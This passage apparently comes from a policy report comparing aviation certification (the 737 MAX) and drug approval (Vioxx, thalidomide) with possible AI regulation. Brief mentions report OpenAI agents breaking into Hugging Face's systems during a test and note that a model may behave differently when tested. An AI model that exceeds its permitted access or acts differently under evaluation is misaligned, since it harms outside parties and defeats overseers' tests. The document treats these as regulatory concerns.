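Ratings can therefore protect people outside the car if raters combine their safety with the occupant safety that buyers want in a single score. A parent who insists on five stars for her children's sake also pays for a softer hood, whether or not she cares about pedestrians. Ratings are less effective at discouraging heavy cars and high hoods, because many buyers want those features and would accept a lower rating to get them.

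## Aviation: crashes, competition and certification

Airlines have a stronger commercial reason than carmakers to avoid accidents, because most victims of a plane crash are the airline's own customers and crashes are widely reported. Arnold Barnett counted 51 front-page stories in the New York Times on the dangers of commercial jets in the year to September 1989, and seven on cancer. Per 1,000 American deaths from each cause, that was 138 stories about jets and 0.02 about cancer. Rose (1991) cites these figures in *Fear of Flying?*, a review of economic research on airline safety. Customers and investors should therefore be more likely to punish danger in aviation than in other industries.

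Airlines rarely claim to be safer than their rivals, although in theory offering different levels of safety would let them compete less on price. Savage explains in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that passengers wouldn't notice above-average safety and so wouldn't pay more for it.

### What a crash costs an airline

In Savage's model, safety costs an airline

*e*(*S*) + (1 − *S*)*D*

per flight, where *S* is the probability that the flight avoids a crash, *e*(*S*) is what the airline spends on prevention and *D* is what it loses in a crash. Suppose extra pilot training costs $50 a flight and prevents one crash in every million flights. Each crash prevented then costs $50 million, which most people would consider worthwhile for a plane with 100 passengers. But an airline that cares only about its own costs will pay for the training only if *D* is more than $50 million.

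Insurance covers most of the direct cost of a crash, so researchers have used event studies of share prices to estimate the rest. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) and *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) studied airlines. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) studied aircraft manufacturers. The airline losses in the table are in 1990 dollars.

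| Study | Crashes | Average fall in share price | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borenstein and Zimmerman | 62 fatal crashes with passengers aboard, 1962–85 | 1.5% over two days | $12 million |
| Mitchell and Maloney | 34 crashes due to pilot error, 1964–87 | 2.3% over two days | $31 million |
| Chalk | 19 fatal crashes in which a fault in the plane played a part | about 4% over five days | $21 million |

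With losses of this size, the airline in the example wouldn't pay for the training unless its insurer noticed the improvement and lowered the premium. Borenstein and Zimmerman concluded that the fall in an airline's value was statistically significant but small compared with a crash's total cost to society.

Mitchell and Maloney also looked at 22 crashes that weren't the airline's fault. Share prices fell about half as much as they did after crashes that were, and the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors punish only airlines that are to blame. Rose doubts this, because the falls in share price after the two kinds of crash don't differ significantly. Mitchell and Maloney estimated that higher insurance premiums accounted for a third to a half of the fall after crashes caused by pilot error. Part of the penalty therefore comes from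 insurers, who know more about airlines than passengers do.

Passengers reacted little to crashes. Borenstein and Zimmerman found almost no effect on demand between 1960 and 1977, when the government still controlled fares and routes. After 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, airlines lost an estimated 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, mostly within two months of the crash. That loss would be worth more than $100 million in revenue for the average airline, but the estimate is very uncertain and much larger than the fall in share values.

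A weak reaction to a crash may be sensible. Suppose passengers think there is a 10 percent chance that an airline is twice as dangerous as a normal one. A crash should raise that chance to about 18 percent (0.2/1.1), which increases their estimate of the risk on the next flight by only 7 percent. Rose pointed out that one can't tell from the studies whether the threat of a ruined reputation keeps airlines careful or whether passengers fail to punish careless ones. Scheraga and Ornstein were more pessimistic in *Market forces and airline safety*. They attributed the share price movements to short-term trading and found that these gave airlines no direct motive to improve safety.

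### Punishing the maker of the plane

Chalk's average depends heavily on one accident. On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. Shares in its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, fell about 10 percent in four days. They fell another 10 percent when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew the DC-10's certificate, grounding the whole fleet. Chalk's data show no statistically significant effect for crashes of Boeing or Lockheed planes.

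Chalk argued that regulation and lawsuits couldn't explain the whole loss and that market forces also encouraged manufacturers to make planes safe. Passengers' behaviour offers little support for this. On 18 routes that Barnett and a colleague studied, travellers didn't systematically avoid DC-10s in the six months after the Chicago crash. After another DC-10 crash in 1989, one in three passengers who would normally have booked the plane avoided it for two weeks, but after eight weeks bookings were within 10 percent of their earlier level. McDonnell Douglas's shares barely reacted to that crash. In 1979, investors may have feared an expensive FAA order more than the loss of passengers.

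Manufacturers sell their planes to airlines, which should be much harder to fool than passengers because they employ engineers who can judge a plane. Even so, airlines later lacked crucial information about the 737 MAX.

### Whether poorer airlines have more accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined whether airlines have more accidents when they are short of money. She used data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. She used the previous year's margin so that low profits caused by accidents would not be mistaken for a cause of them. She also adjusted for conditions such as flight length and the difficulty of flying in Alaska.

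An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with about 7 percent fewer accidents, or 3.17 instead of 3.42 per million departures. The effect was somewhat stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so it is unlikely to arise simply because some airlines had managers who were good at both profits and safety. Smaller airlines seemed to account for most of the effect. The largest showed no clear link, possibly because regulators watched them more closely or because they could borrow more easily in bad years.

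These results suggest that competition could reduce safety by cutting profits. But safety kept improving after 1978, when Congress let airlines compete freely on fares and routes while keeping the FAA's safety rules. The accident rate was 54 percent lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. Better technology was already lowering the rate before 1978, so the decline shouldn't be credited to deregulation, but price competition evidently didn't stop it.

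In 1978, the FAA also tightened its rules for commuter airlines, which fly small planes on short routes. These airlines' passenger death rate fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Most of the improvement was in crashes caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, the kinds of crashes that the new maintenance and training rules could plausibly affect.

Stricter rules can also cause deaths if they make flying more expensive. In an example from a Cato Institute article, a 10 percent rise in fares increases road travel by 2 percent. Driving is far more dangerous per mile, so the extra road deaths could exceed the lives saved in the air. This is a reason to weigh the cost of each safety rule, but it doesn't help passengers judge an airline's maintenance for themselves.

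### How regulators look for danger before a crash

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but a new airliner needs pre-market approval, which means a regulator must judge the evidence that it is safe before airlines can fly passengers in it. The manufacturer applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which covers the design. The manufacturer and the FAA settle which rules apply, and the FAA adds special conditions for features the existing rules don't cover. They then agree on how the manufacturer will show that it meets each rule, by calculation, laboratory test or test flight. The manufacturer produces the evidence, and the FAA or someone it has authorised checks it. The factory needs a separate approval, and each finished plane needs its own certificate.

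Type certification makes the manufacturer look for faults before an accident, whereas share prices respond after one. Worse failures have to be rarer. A failure that would destroy the plane should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault should be able to cause one.

A well-designed aircraft can still crash if an airline neglects it. Airlines therefore need an operating certificate, and to get one they have to show that their maintenance, training and procedures are adequate. Pilots need a licence, extra qualifications for large aircraft types, and regular checks. Regulators can act on poor maintenance records that passengers never see. The European Union, for instance, barred the Indonesian airline Lion Air from its airspace between 2007 and 2016.

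When a plane crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. In 1975, Congress separated the board completely from the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA. The board can't write rules or impose fines, but it can recommend changes to anyone, and it is free to conclude that the FAA made a mistake. A rival airline can infer from a falling share price that investors expect losses, but not which part broke. After the Chicago crash, investigators found that American Airlines had damaged the DC-10 by using a shortcut when removing its engine for maintenance. Another airline was using a similar method, so the finding mattered beyond American.

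Confidential reporting lets airlines learn from accidents that almost happened. In 1974 a TWA plane hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots but not TWA's. Since 1976 pilots and others have been able to report such events to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. Investors can't react to a near miss they never hear about, and an airline that feared their reaction would have a reason to hide it.

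### Competition and the design of the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX went through this system and still crashed twice in five months. Boeing developed it in response to competition from Airbus. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its popular short-haul plane with engines that used much less fuel. The following summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, decided to buy hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing had been considering a new plane, but that would have taken years longer, so it put new engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967.

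Airlines wanted to avoid retraining their pilots. If the MAX flew enough like the previous 737, pilots could switch after a short computer course instead of a session in a flight simulator. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training. Southwest's first order was for 150 planes, so that promise alone could have cost Boeing $150 million.

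The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser about four times as far as originally planned. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the plane had two of them. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, because describing it might have led regulators to demand more training.

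Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond within about four seconds. Because of this assumption, Boeing could treat the failure as less than catastrophic and so rely on one sensor. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing didn't tell the FAA.

The airlines also lacked information. An alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the planes. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided to fix it in a later software update, and didn't tell the airlines or the FAA until after the first crash. Professional buyers can judge a product only by what the seller tells them or what they can test.

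### When the manufacturer checks itself

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to carry out checks on its behalf. These employees know the design well, but the manufacturer pays them and controls their careers. The FAA at first kept most of the MAX's certification plans for itself, then delegated the large majority to Boeing. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the authorised Boeing employees who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

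The FAA also approved the MAX as a change to an existing design. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes the MAX as the twelfth variant of the original 737. This route saves money because the manufacturer doesn't have to prove everything again, but it also rewards a company for presenting new features as small changes. The report blames Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness for the crashes, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

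Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. If so, the rules were inadequate. Every manufacturer faced the same legal standard, which should have removed the advantage of skipping safety work, but Boeing had considerable influence over the judgment of whether its own plane met it. Competition with Airbus could therefore affect the safety checks as well as the plane's design.

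### Two crashes in five months

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a faulty sensor that a mechanic had just installed. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the flight deck worked out that the crew should cut electrical power to the stabiliser, which let them land safely. The captain reported several warnings to the maintenance staff but did not mention that the crew had cut the power.

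The next day a different crew took off in the same plane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Poor maintenance contributed, but the captain had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours and the first officer for more than 4,200, so inexperience is not a convincing explanation.

The FAA told airlines in November how pilots should respond to such a failure, but its directive didn't name MCAS. In December, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It still let the planes fly while Boeing rewrote the software.

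On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. China grounded its MAX planes the next day, and European regulators followed. The FAA waited until 13 March to ground the MAX, after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage had linked the crashes, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

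### The bill for Boeing

Boeing's shares fell by nearly 7 percent on the day of the Lion Air crash, but they recovered and reached a record high on 1 March 2019, so the fall no longer served as a warning by the time of the second crash. In the two trading days after that crash, the shares fell by 11 percent, which cut Boeing's value by about $27 billion. This penalty was far larger than the $21 million in Chalk's study, but it came after the two crashes had killed 346 people.

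By January 2020 Boeing had estimated the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion, including compensation for airlines. In 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Most of this was compensation, and the criminal fine was $243.6 million, equal to Boeing's estimated saving from avoiding simulator training.

The fine took back no more than the gain, so it would deter a company only if the company were certain to get caught. Boeing's total costs were much larger, but even they might not deter a manager who underestimates the risk. If avoiding the training saved $243.6 million and a disaster would cost $18 billion, the gamble looks worthwhile to a manager who thinks the chance of a disaster is below about 1.4 percent. It would look even better if the manager also counted the sales Boeing might otherwise have lost to Airbus.

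### The 2020 reform and Boeing today

Congress tightened the certification system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can change a plane's flight path without the pilot's command. The FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and it can't delegate checks of certain critical features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The act also set penalties for supervisors who pressure these employees and strengthened protections for manufacturers' staff who report safety problems.

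Delegation continued because the FAA would have needed far more engineers to replace it. The act would have barred the FAA from certifying planes after 2022 unless they had a modern crew alerting system. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX, the 737-7 and 737-10, so Congress exempted them in exchange for other safety improvements.

The act didn't solve the problems in Boeing's factories. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. Nobody died, but the FAA capped production at 38 MAX planes a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, as The Independent reported. A cap takes effect immediately and costs the manufacturer more as demand rises, so it may influence the company more than a fine imposed years later.

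Boeing still has plenty of customers. It had a record order backlog of $745 billion at the end of September 2026, according to UA.News' *Boeing receives certification for 737-7 and 737-10, narrows loss* (2026). The FAA has now certified both remaining versions of the MAX. Boeing lost $116 million in the third quarter, down from $5.3 billion a year earlier. In the same quarter it paid about $0.7 billion under a settlement with the Justice Department, more than seven years after the second crash.

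Airbus delivered 621 planes in the first ten months of 2026 and Boeing delivered 524, according to AviationPros' *Boeing’s Max Deliveries Fall To Lowest Count in a Year* (2026). Boeing is struggling to make enough wings to build 47 MAX planes a month and plans to cut about 5 percent of its commercial workforce. It has plenty of demand, though. Boursorama's *Boeing a livré 524 avions sur dix mois* (2026) reports 4,654 unfilled orders for the 737, which would take more than eight years to build at 47 a month. Airlines that distrust Boeing have only one other large supplier, Airbus, which also has years of orders to fill. Most AI customers can change supplier much faster, though they too have few companies to choose from at the frontier.

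### How far the comparison with AI goes

Aviation regulators have much better evidence than AI regulators would. A plane crash leaves wreckage, flight recorders and a known number of victims. After an AI-assisted crime, the developer may hold the only record of what the model did.

Crashes and near misses have also been frequent enough to learn from. In the early and mid-1980s, the airlines in Rose's study had about three accidents and 87 reported incidents per million departures. Engineers can combine such records with tests of individual parts to estimate how often a system will fail. Nobody has comparable data on an AI system helping to make a biological weapon or escaping human control, so a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would be almost impossible to verify.

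Type certification is also slow. The MAX took about five years from application to approval, even though it was the twelfth variant of the 737, while AI companies release new models every few months. But they present some of these releases as updates to models they have already tested, so a regulator would have to decide, as with the MAX, when a change is large enough to need a new evaluation.

Independent investigation would be easier to copy. METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face break-in by arrangement with OpenAI, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate. A similar body for AI could demand records and publish findings that other AI companies could use. Its investigations would serve a different purpose from the regular audits that some AI laws require.

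Confidential reporting could make AI companies more willing to search their records for failures, as Anthropic did, because they could share near misses without naming themselves. But they would have less reason to take part than pilots, who may have to fly a dangerous approach again after reporting it.

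## Medicines: approval before sale and its costs

Drug companies, like airlines, mostly harm their own customers when a product fails, so they have a commercial reason to be careful. American law still makes them prove that a new medicine is safe and that it works before they can sell it. Congress added the safety requirement in 1938 and the effectiveness requirement in 1962, each time after a disaster.

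### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance of the new "Elixir Sulfanilamide", but not its toxicity. The elixir killed more than 100 people, many of them children. A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981).

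Selling an untested poison was legal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the stock only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Ballentine notes that selling toxic drugs was bad for business even then. But a company that fears losing customers will test its product only if it suspects a problem, and Massengill's owner said he could not have foreseen the deaths.

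A stronger drug bill had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's history of the law. After the deaths, Congress passed it as the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. Under the act, companies had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and they could start selling it if the agency didn't object within a set period.

In 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it (Clarke, *50 Years Ago*). Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence unconvincing and kept asking for more. About a year later, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. It eventually caused more than 10,000 cases worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States, but about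 20,000 Americans took it in what amounted to an unregulated trial.

The FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains that the amendments required "substantial evidence" that a drug works for the use on its label. The FDA also had to approve each drug explicitly, rather than allow it by letting a deadline pass. The efficacy requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which worked as a sedative. Kelsey had kept it off the market under the existing safety law. The requirement was also expensive to meet, because showing that a drug works usually takes larger trials than ruling out an obvious poison.

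### Why doctors can't judge from experience

Massengill's poison killed people within weeks, but many drugs cause harm that looks like ordinary illness. Suppose a drug raises the number of patients who have a heart attack or stroke over three years from 20 in 1,000 to 36 in 1,000. A doctor with 100 patients on the drug would expect about four cases instead of two. But about one doctor in seven would see four or more even if the drug were harmless, so few would notice a problem.

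A randomised trial shows whether patients became ill or recovered because of a drug or would have done so anyway. Researchers assign a large number of patients by chance either to the drug or to a placebo or another treatment, so other causes of illness or recovery should affect both groups about equally. But no single doctor or patient has much reason to pay for a trial whose results help everyone, and a manufacturer may prefer not to know the results.

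### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then has to tell the FDA how it plans to test the drug on people, and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. Human trials normally have three phases. The sizes and durations in the table are the FDA's typical figures, and the success rates come from an industry analysis of trials between 2011 and 2020.

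| Stage | Main purpose | Patients or volunteers | Usual length | Share that go on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | 52% |
| Phase 2 | First evidence that it works, side effects | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Comparison with a placebo or another treatment | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 58% |
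| FDA review | Benefits against risks | None | About 8 to 12 months | 91% approved |

Multiplying the four rates gives about 8 percent, so roughly one drug in twelve that enters human trials reaches the market. The drugs that did took 10.5 years on average from the first human trial to approval.

The FDA also approves the label, which lists the drug's approved uses, dose and known risks. The company may promote the drug only for those uses, although doctors may prescribe it for others.

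Even a large trial can miss rare side effects. If none of *n* patients has a particular side effect, the risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. For a trial of 3,000 people, that is a risk of one in 1,000, or 1,000 people harmed among a million users. Regulators therefore collect reports of side effects after approval, but doctors and patients fail to report an estimated 90 percent or more of the serious ones, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. The same paper says that manufacturers or regulators eventually withdraw about 4 percent of new drugs because of serious harm that the earlier trials didn't detect.

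### Vioxx and the price of bad news

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was one of those drugs. The FDA approved it as a painkiller in May 1999. Safety was part of its appeal, because older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach bleeding. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that in VIGOR, a Merck trial of 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, those taking Vioxx had roughly half as many serious stomach problems as those taking naproxen.

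*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that the trial also found heart attacks in 0.5 percent of the patients on Vioxx and 0.1 percent of those on naproxen, or about 20 people against four in groups of about 4,000. The researchers suggested that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, as aspirin does. Without a placebo group, the trial couldn't rule this out. But to explain the difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four heart attacks in five, far more than aspirin does.

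The FDA received the results in June 2000, but the label carried no warning about heart attacks and strokes until April 2002. Scientists had urged the agency to ask for another safety trial. It required only precautions on the label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Merck spent $171 million marketing the drug to doctors in 2002, according to ABC News' *Fast Facts on Vioxx*. The FDA had warned the company in 2001 for playing down the risk.

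The bad news reduced Vioxx sales somewhat, according to CNN/Money's *Merck yanks arthritis drug Vioxx* (2004), but the drug still brought in $2.5 billion in 2003. In the first quarter of 2004, nearly two years after the label warning, Merck reported Vioxx sales of $661 million, 30 percent more than a year earlier. Quarterly figures can vary with wholesalers' stocks, but buyers hadn't abandoned the drug.

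Merck found stronger evidence while testing whether Vioxx could also prevent growths in the colon. The trial had 2,600 participants and this time compared the drug with a placebo. The risk of heart attacks and strokes rose among people who had taken Vioxx for more than 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

Estimates of the total harm vary widely. The trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, and more than 80 million people had taken Vioxx. Multiplying the two gives 1.3 million worldwide, but this is probably too high because many people took the drug only briefly. For the United States, *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate of up to 120,000 cardiovascular events, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that hospital stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5 percent while Vioxx was on sale, and that these stays closely tracked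 prescriptions for Vioxx and a similar drug. Stays for three unrelated conditions didn't track those prescriptions, which makes coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Merck's shares fell by $12.07, or nearly 27 percent, to $33 on the day of the withdrawal. The wider market barely moved, so almost all of the fall was an abnormal return. CNN/Money put the loss in market value at $25 billion and the Los Angeles Times (2004) at almost $27 billion. Merck expected a charge of only $700 million to $750 million for the withdrawal itself, according to the Taipei Times (2004). Investors evidently expected years of lost sales and lawsuits.

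In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits, and in 2011 it paid another $950 million to resolve federal charges and claims over its marketing. Its shares had already passed their old price of $45 by the first settlement. Investors may have overreacted in 2004, but Merck had also launched successful new products since then.

The $27 billion loss was probably too small to be an adequate deterrent. Divided by 40,000 to 60,000 deaths, it comes to between $450,000 and $675,000 per death, while American regulators valued preventing a death at $3 million or more. The comparison ignores the patients whom Vioxx spared a stomach bleed, and the number of deaths is uncertain. But the loss would probably still be too small if the true number were half the lower estimate.

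The timing of the penalty also weakened the incentive. Merck sold Vioxx for four years after the FDA received the first trial's results, and the 2007 settlement cost less than two years of sales at the 2003 rate. Investors punished Merck most when it withdrew the drug, though its chief executive said the company could probably have kept selling it with a stronger warning. A company that expects to lose a quarter of its value by admitting a problem has a strong reason to accept a reassuring explanation of doubtful evidence.

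### What recalls cost shareholders

Vioxx was an extreme case, but economists have also estimated the average penalty. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, examined 32 drug recalls from 1974 to 1982. Over ten trading days around the news, the recalling company's shares fell an average of 6.1 percent relative to the market. The direct cost, mainly the value of the recalled stock, averaged only 0.5 percent of the company's value. When a company withdrew the product completely, its shares fell 12 percent.

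Jarrell and Peltzman concluded that such losses must strongly deter drug companies from making defective products, and suggested that the losses might even exceed the harm to society. Their main example was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that its maker, A. H. Robins, withdrew in 1974 after reports of deaths. They estimated that the withdrawal and the lawsuits would cost Robins less than a third of the roughly $150 million its shareholders had lost. But women injured by the device kept suing, and Robins went bankrupt in 1985. The fund to compensate them eventually needed about $2.5 billion, so the stock market had far underestimated the harm in this case.

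Later critics focused on car recalls, which the two economists had also studied. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) corrected several problems in the data and found little evidence that these recalls hurt shareholders. Marcus and Bromiley (1988), in *The Rationale for Regulation*, found a fall in share prices in the first two days, but it had almost disappeared after ten. Most of the effect came from Chrysler, which was close to bankruptcy for part of the period. Marcus and Bromiley doubted that managers would change a car's design because of such a brief loss.

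The drug results are more reliable. Share prices fell in 29 of the 32 cases and didn't recover over the following 50 trading days. But the FDA was already screening new drugs and overseeing recalls, so the results can't show how well investors would discipline drug companies without a regulator.

Fear of new rules can itself lower share prices. Dranove and Olsen (1994), in *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements*, found that news of dangerous drugs in the early 1960s lowered share prices across the industry, although sales of other drugs didn't fall. European companies with little business in America were unaffected. Investors apparently expected Congress to demand costlier testing. When drugs were recalled in the 1970s and 1980s, only their makers lost value. This contradicts Jarrell and Peltzman, who found that rivals lost about 1 percent too.

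### Drugs that arrive late or never

In 1973 Peltzman published the best-known case against the 1962 amendments. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year in the years after it. He found little sign that the drugs the law kept out were mainly useless. He estimated that patients' net loss from the law was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their spending on medicines.

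His figures probably exaggerate the law's effect. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it also fell in Britain, which had no such law. Companies may already have made many of the easier discoveries. But a requirement that adds years of trials would probably discourage some research, especially on drugs that have few buyers because they treat rare diseases.

Other critics pointed to the "drug lag", the delay before Americans could get medicines already available abroad. In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many useful drugs, including treatments for heart disease and asthma, had reached Britain first. The delay also spared Americans some harmful drugs. The heart drug practolol, introduced in Britain in 1970, damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker later had to restrict its use. Since 1992 the FDA has charged companies fees to pay for more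 reviewers, and the United States now often approves new drugs before Europe does.

A regulator can make two kinds of mistake. Suppose a new drug has a probability *p* of being dangerous. If it is safe, it will save 1,000 lives a year. If it is dangerous, it will kill 5,000 people before anyone discovers the problem. One more year of trials would settle the matter. Approving the drug now saves more lives than waiting if

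1,000 × (1 − *p*) > 5,000 × *p*,

which is true when *p* is below one in six. At a *p* of 10 percent, waiting costs 900 expected lives and saves 500, so the regulator should approve the drug.

But the regulator's incentives favour waiting. Newspapers can name the victims of a bad drug, while the people who die waiting for a good one seldom know it would have saved them. If the regulator gives a death from delay a tenth of the weight of a death from the drug, it will insist on the extra year unless *p* is below about 2 percent. For any drug with a *p* between 2 and 17 percent, the extra year then causes more deaths than it prevents.

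### Approval as a reason to buy

Approval can increase drug companies' sales, though critics usually count it as a cost to them. Suppose a good drug is worth $200 to a patient, a bad one does $100 of harm, and each sells for $80. If half of all new drugs are bad and patients can't tell which, a new drug is worth 0.5 × $200 − 0.5 × $100 = $50 on average. Nobody buys it at $80, so the maker of a good drug sells nothing. If a regulator rejects enough bad drugs that 90 percent of those on sale are good, the average value rises to $170 and patients buy.

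*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) makes the stronger claim that approval can increase sales even if it hardly improves the average product, because companies must then produce information they would not otherwise have paid for.

In their model, neither the company nor the regulator knows a product's true quality, but the company has a better estimate. If the product succeeded in 3 of 10 earlier tests, its expected quality is 0.30. The company profits from any sale, so without regulation it would sell immediately. A regulator that requires at least 0.32 would refuse approval. One more success would raise the estimate to 4/11, or 0.36, so the company has a reason to pay for another test. A weaker product with 2 successes in 10 would need two more in a row to reach 4/12, or 0.33. The regulator and the doctors who later read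 the label therefore learn something about which kind of product it is. In the model, consumers are then more willing to try new products and better at switching to better ones.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they left out some of the costs of approval, so their model doesn't show that approval is worthwhile overall. Grennan and Town's *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* weighs costs and benefits by comparing medical devices in the United States and the European Union, which required less testing. It finds that the American requirements were close to the best balance between better information and later access, and that Europe would have gained from more testing. The data are on stents, which keep heart arteries open, so the right balance for other products may differ.

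A careful AI company that can't prove to customers that its products are safe could likewise gain from a trusted approval, even an expensive one. But approval gives customers little reason to pay for protecting strangers, so for dangers to strangers, the regulator's power to block a sale matters more than the confidence approval gives customers.

### What approval would need in order to work for AI

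Several people have proposed an approval agency for AI. *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours approval for frontier models, says governments should take several other steps first. Drug approval depends on three conditions that a general AI model doesn't easily meet.

The FDA approves a drug for a defined use, so it can weigh the drug's risks against its benefit for that use. It might accept side effects in a cancer drug that would lead it to reject the same drug as a headache remedy. A general AI model has many uses, such as writing software and answering medical questions, so there is no single benefit to weigh against its risks. Approval before sale suits narrower AI products better. By 2024 the FDA had authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI, many for specific tasks such as finding signs of disease in a scan. A regulator could similarly approve a general model for particular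 uses, but customers might still use it for others, just as doctors prescribe drugs for unapproved purposes.

Trials also need a measurable endpoint, such as the number of heart attacks in a drug trial. Researchers can't run a trial that waits for a model to help someone cause a catastrophe, so they have to use substitutes, such as whether the model gives useful answers to questions about dangerous viruses. Nobody knows exactly how well these predict real harm. The 3/*n* rule applies here too. A model that behaves well in 3,000 independent tests could still misbehave as often as once in 1,000 similar uses, and popular models have hundreds of millions of users. A model, unlike a pill, may also behave differently during a test.

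Finally, the approved product has to stay the same. Elixir Sulfanilamide shows how much a small change can matter, since Massengill just put a drug with a good safety record into a new solvent. AI models change far more often than airliners, and customers connect them to new tools or train them further. To avoid a new review for every change, the FDA lets makers of AI medical devices get advance approval for a plan that lists specific changes and the tests each must pass. That works for changes the manufacturer can foresee, but a new frontier model may have abilities that its developer didn't predict.

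A regulator could still borrow the idea of phases by letting a few users try a model before everyone can. But drug trials mainly endanger volunteers, whereas an AI test can harm outsiders who haven't agreed to take part, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. An AI regulator would therefore need to control the early trials as strictly as the final sale.

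## AI safety laws and proposals to take safety out of competition

Neither the European Union nor any American state makes a company get approval before it sells a frontier AI model. Their laws mostly require companies to test their models, publish their safety practices and report accidents. This gives customers and governments more information, but the rules remove the advantage of skipping safety work only if breaking them costs a company more than it saves.

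### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which the European Commission defines as models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train. The Commission presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, though it is reviewing this threshold. *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, as published by RGPD, requires companies with such models to test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

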